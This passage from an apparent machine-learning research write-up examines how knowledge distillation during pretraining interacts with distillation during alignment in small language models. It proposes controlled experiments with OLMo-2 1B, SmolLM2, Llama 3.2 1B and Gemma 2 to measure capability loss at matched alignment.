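With reinforcement learning, the student distilled from the aligned 360M model did better on reward, closeness to the target and coverage of the original distribution. With DPO, it again did better on reward and closeness, but the student aligned after distillation had slightly better coverage. Cha and Cho averaged three runs and plotted the results without giving numbers for the gaps.

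The student aligned after distillation roughly fills the (1, 0) cell of the four-cell design. The other student fits no cell because it got both its language ability and its alignment from the same distillation, so it has no base model of its own. The experiment lacks the other three cells: the ordinary student aligned without a teacher (0, 0), the ordinary student aligned with one (0, 1), and the distilled student that has another teacher in post-training (1, 1), which is the cell that contains the released models. It also lacks capability benchmarks from before and after alignment, so it can't measure any loss of capability.

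The two pipelines differ in model size as well as order. One aligns a 135M model and the other a 360M model, which might be easier to align even without distillation. Aligning a 135M model trained directly on the 1.7B model's passages would help separate the effects of size and order.

The distillation also differs from Gemma 2's because these students trained on text that the teacher wrote, not on its full probabilities. Cha and Cho, in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found that students lose coverage as the teacher becomes more selective, so they could lose less if the teacher's probabilities aren't sharpened. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning calls what Cha and Cho try to recover "target capabilities", but in the SmolLM2 test the target is text to which another 135M model assigns high probability, which is very different from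 mathematics or factual recall.

The four-cell experiment could still test a prediction of their argument. If distillation removes rare desirable behaviour, a distilled base model should lose little when weakly aligned, but unusually much when trained to the same level of alignment as the others. The alignment tests would need to include rare behaviour, such as refusing an unusual harmful request, because tests of common instructions alone could miss the problem.

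### A feasible version with an open 1B model

OLMo-2 1B is a good candidate, because Ai2's *OLMo* provides the training code and checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, and He and colleagues have released their mid-training code. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Start from the checkpoint that had trained on 4 trillion tokens without a teacher.
2. Mid-train it six times on the same 60 billion tokens, three times with ordinary targets and three times with the 7B base model as teacher. Give each ordinary run the same data order as one distilled run.
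3. Post-train all six base models with both recipes, saving versions at several strengths.
4. Compare costs at matched alignment, using the measuring procedure described earlier.

By the operation counts above, the six mid-training runs would take about a sixth of the computation used to train the starting checkpoint. He and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for each stage except DPO, so this is a project for a well-funded laboratory. On-policy distillation is also at least technically possible with this family. hapticpaper's *OLMo-2 1B Distilled (reasoning traces)* (2026) describes a version of the 1B assistant that learned from a 7B OLMo 3 model's token-level feedback on the 1B model's own answers. That 1B model had already been through post-training, so it can't fill one of the experiment's cells.

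Researchers could estimate the noise before running the full experiment. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* includes the separate mid-training runs that Ai2 averaged to make the final model. Putting each run through the same post-training would show how much final scores vary between ordinary base models, and so how many runs the experiment needs. A cheap pilot could use a 360M SmolLM2 student with a 1.7B teacher, a pair in which He and colleagues saw the same trade-off between reasoning and recall, though with noisier results.

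The full experiment would estimate the resources required under all four training combinations, the saving from alignment distillation on each base model, and the interaction, which is the difference between those two savings. A large positive interaction would show that alignment distillation saves much less when the base model was also distilled in pretraining. If the interaction were near zero and the saving were substantial on both base models, the case for crediting alignment distillation would be much stronger.

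Those conclusions would apply to a 1B model that had a teacher only late in pretraining, unlike Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training from random weights would be closer to how those two models were trained, but a briefly trained model scores so low on some tests that its score can't fall much further. On MMLU, this student was still near chance after 4 trillion tokens. A from-scratch version would have to rely on tests that a briefly trained model can already do, such as simple factual recall.

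### A cheaper version with released base weights

Anyone who can afford post-training but not pretraining could run the two recipes on the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. This would estimate K(1, 0) − K(1, 1), the amount by which alignment distillation reduces K in models that already had a pretraining teacher. Existing re-alignment studies are similar, but they don't combine a control free of larger models, matched alignment, and a wide set of capability tests.

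A result near zero, with a narrow interval, would count against the claim that these base models need an alignment teacher to keep their abilities. It would apply only to the recipe and teacher tested, since Meta and Google DeepMind have not released theirs. If the models clearly lost less ability with a teacher, that would show that a teacher helps even a distilled base model, but not how much loss pretraining distillation had already prevented.

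Adding the base version of OLMo-2 1B also gives an estimate of K(0, 0) − K(0, 1), the reduction in K from alignment distillation without pretraining distillation. The difference between this reduction and the one for Llama 3.2 1B combines the interaction with every other difference between the model families, including their text, token counts and inherited weights. If alignment distillation reduced K by 6 points on OLMo-2 1B and by 1 point on Llama 3.2 1B, the gap could be due to Llama's earlier distillation or to its having begun as part of an 8B model.
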